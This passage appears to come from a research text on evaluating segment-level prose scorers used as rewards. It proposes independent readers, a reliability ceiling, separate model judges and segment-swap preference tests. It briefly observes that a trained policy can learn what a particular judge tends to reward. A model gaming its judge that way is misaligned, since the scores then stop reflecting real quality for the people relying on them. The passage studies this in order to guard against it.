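A fair test of a prose scorer would use new texts written by the policy after training on the scorer's rewards, when the scores are most likely to be wrong. Readers who had no part in labelling the training data would rate every segment on a specific question, such as whether it is clear or whether it adds anything. They would rate each segment twice, first with only the text up to and including that segment, as the scorer does, and again after reading the whole text. The difference between the two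 ratings would show how much a scorer's judgement is limited by not having the later text.

The results need the readers' agreement beside the model's. Suppose that two readers' ratings of the same segments correlate at $\rho$, and that readers differ from a shared opinion only at random. A perfect scorer of that shared opinion would correlate with the average of $k$ readers at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}.$$

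With $\rho = 0.4$, the highest correlation a scorer can be expected to reach is 0.63 with one reader's ratings and 0.88 with the average of five readers' ratings. A scorer that reaches 0.6 would be close to the maximum in the first case and well below it in the second. If readers form groups with different tastes instead of varying at random, the tester should report how well the scorer predicts each group's ratings.

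Any model judge used in the evaluation should be separate from the one that gave the rewards, preferably from another developer, and testers should check it against the same readers. This is becoming more important as model judges replace trained reward models in writing tasks. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, uses a model judge to give the reward because a trained reward model reduces quality to one number and goes out of date as the policy changes. A judge with a detailed list of criteria avoids the first problem, but the policy can still learn what that particular judge tends to reward.

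Segment ratings would still not prove that a better segment makes a better text. Researchers could test this by replacing one segment of a finished text with an alternative that the scorer ranks lower, fixing any broken references, and asking readers which complete version they prefer. Repeating this for many segments would give a rough equivalent of progress for prose, based on readers' choices instead of a right answer.
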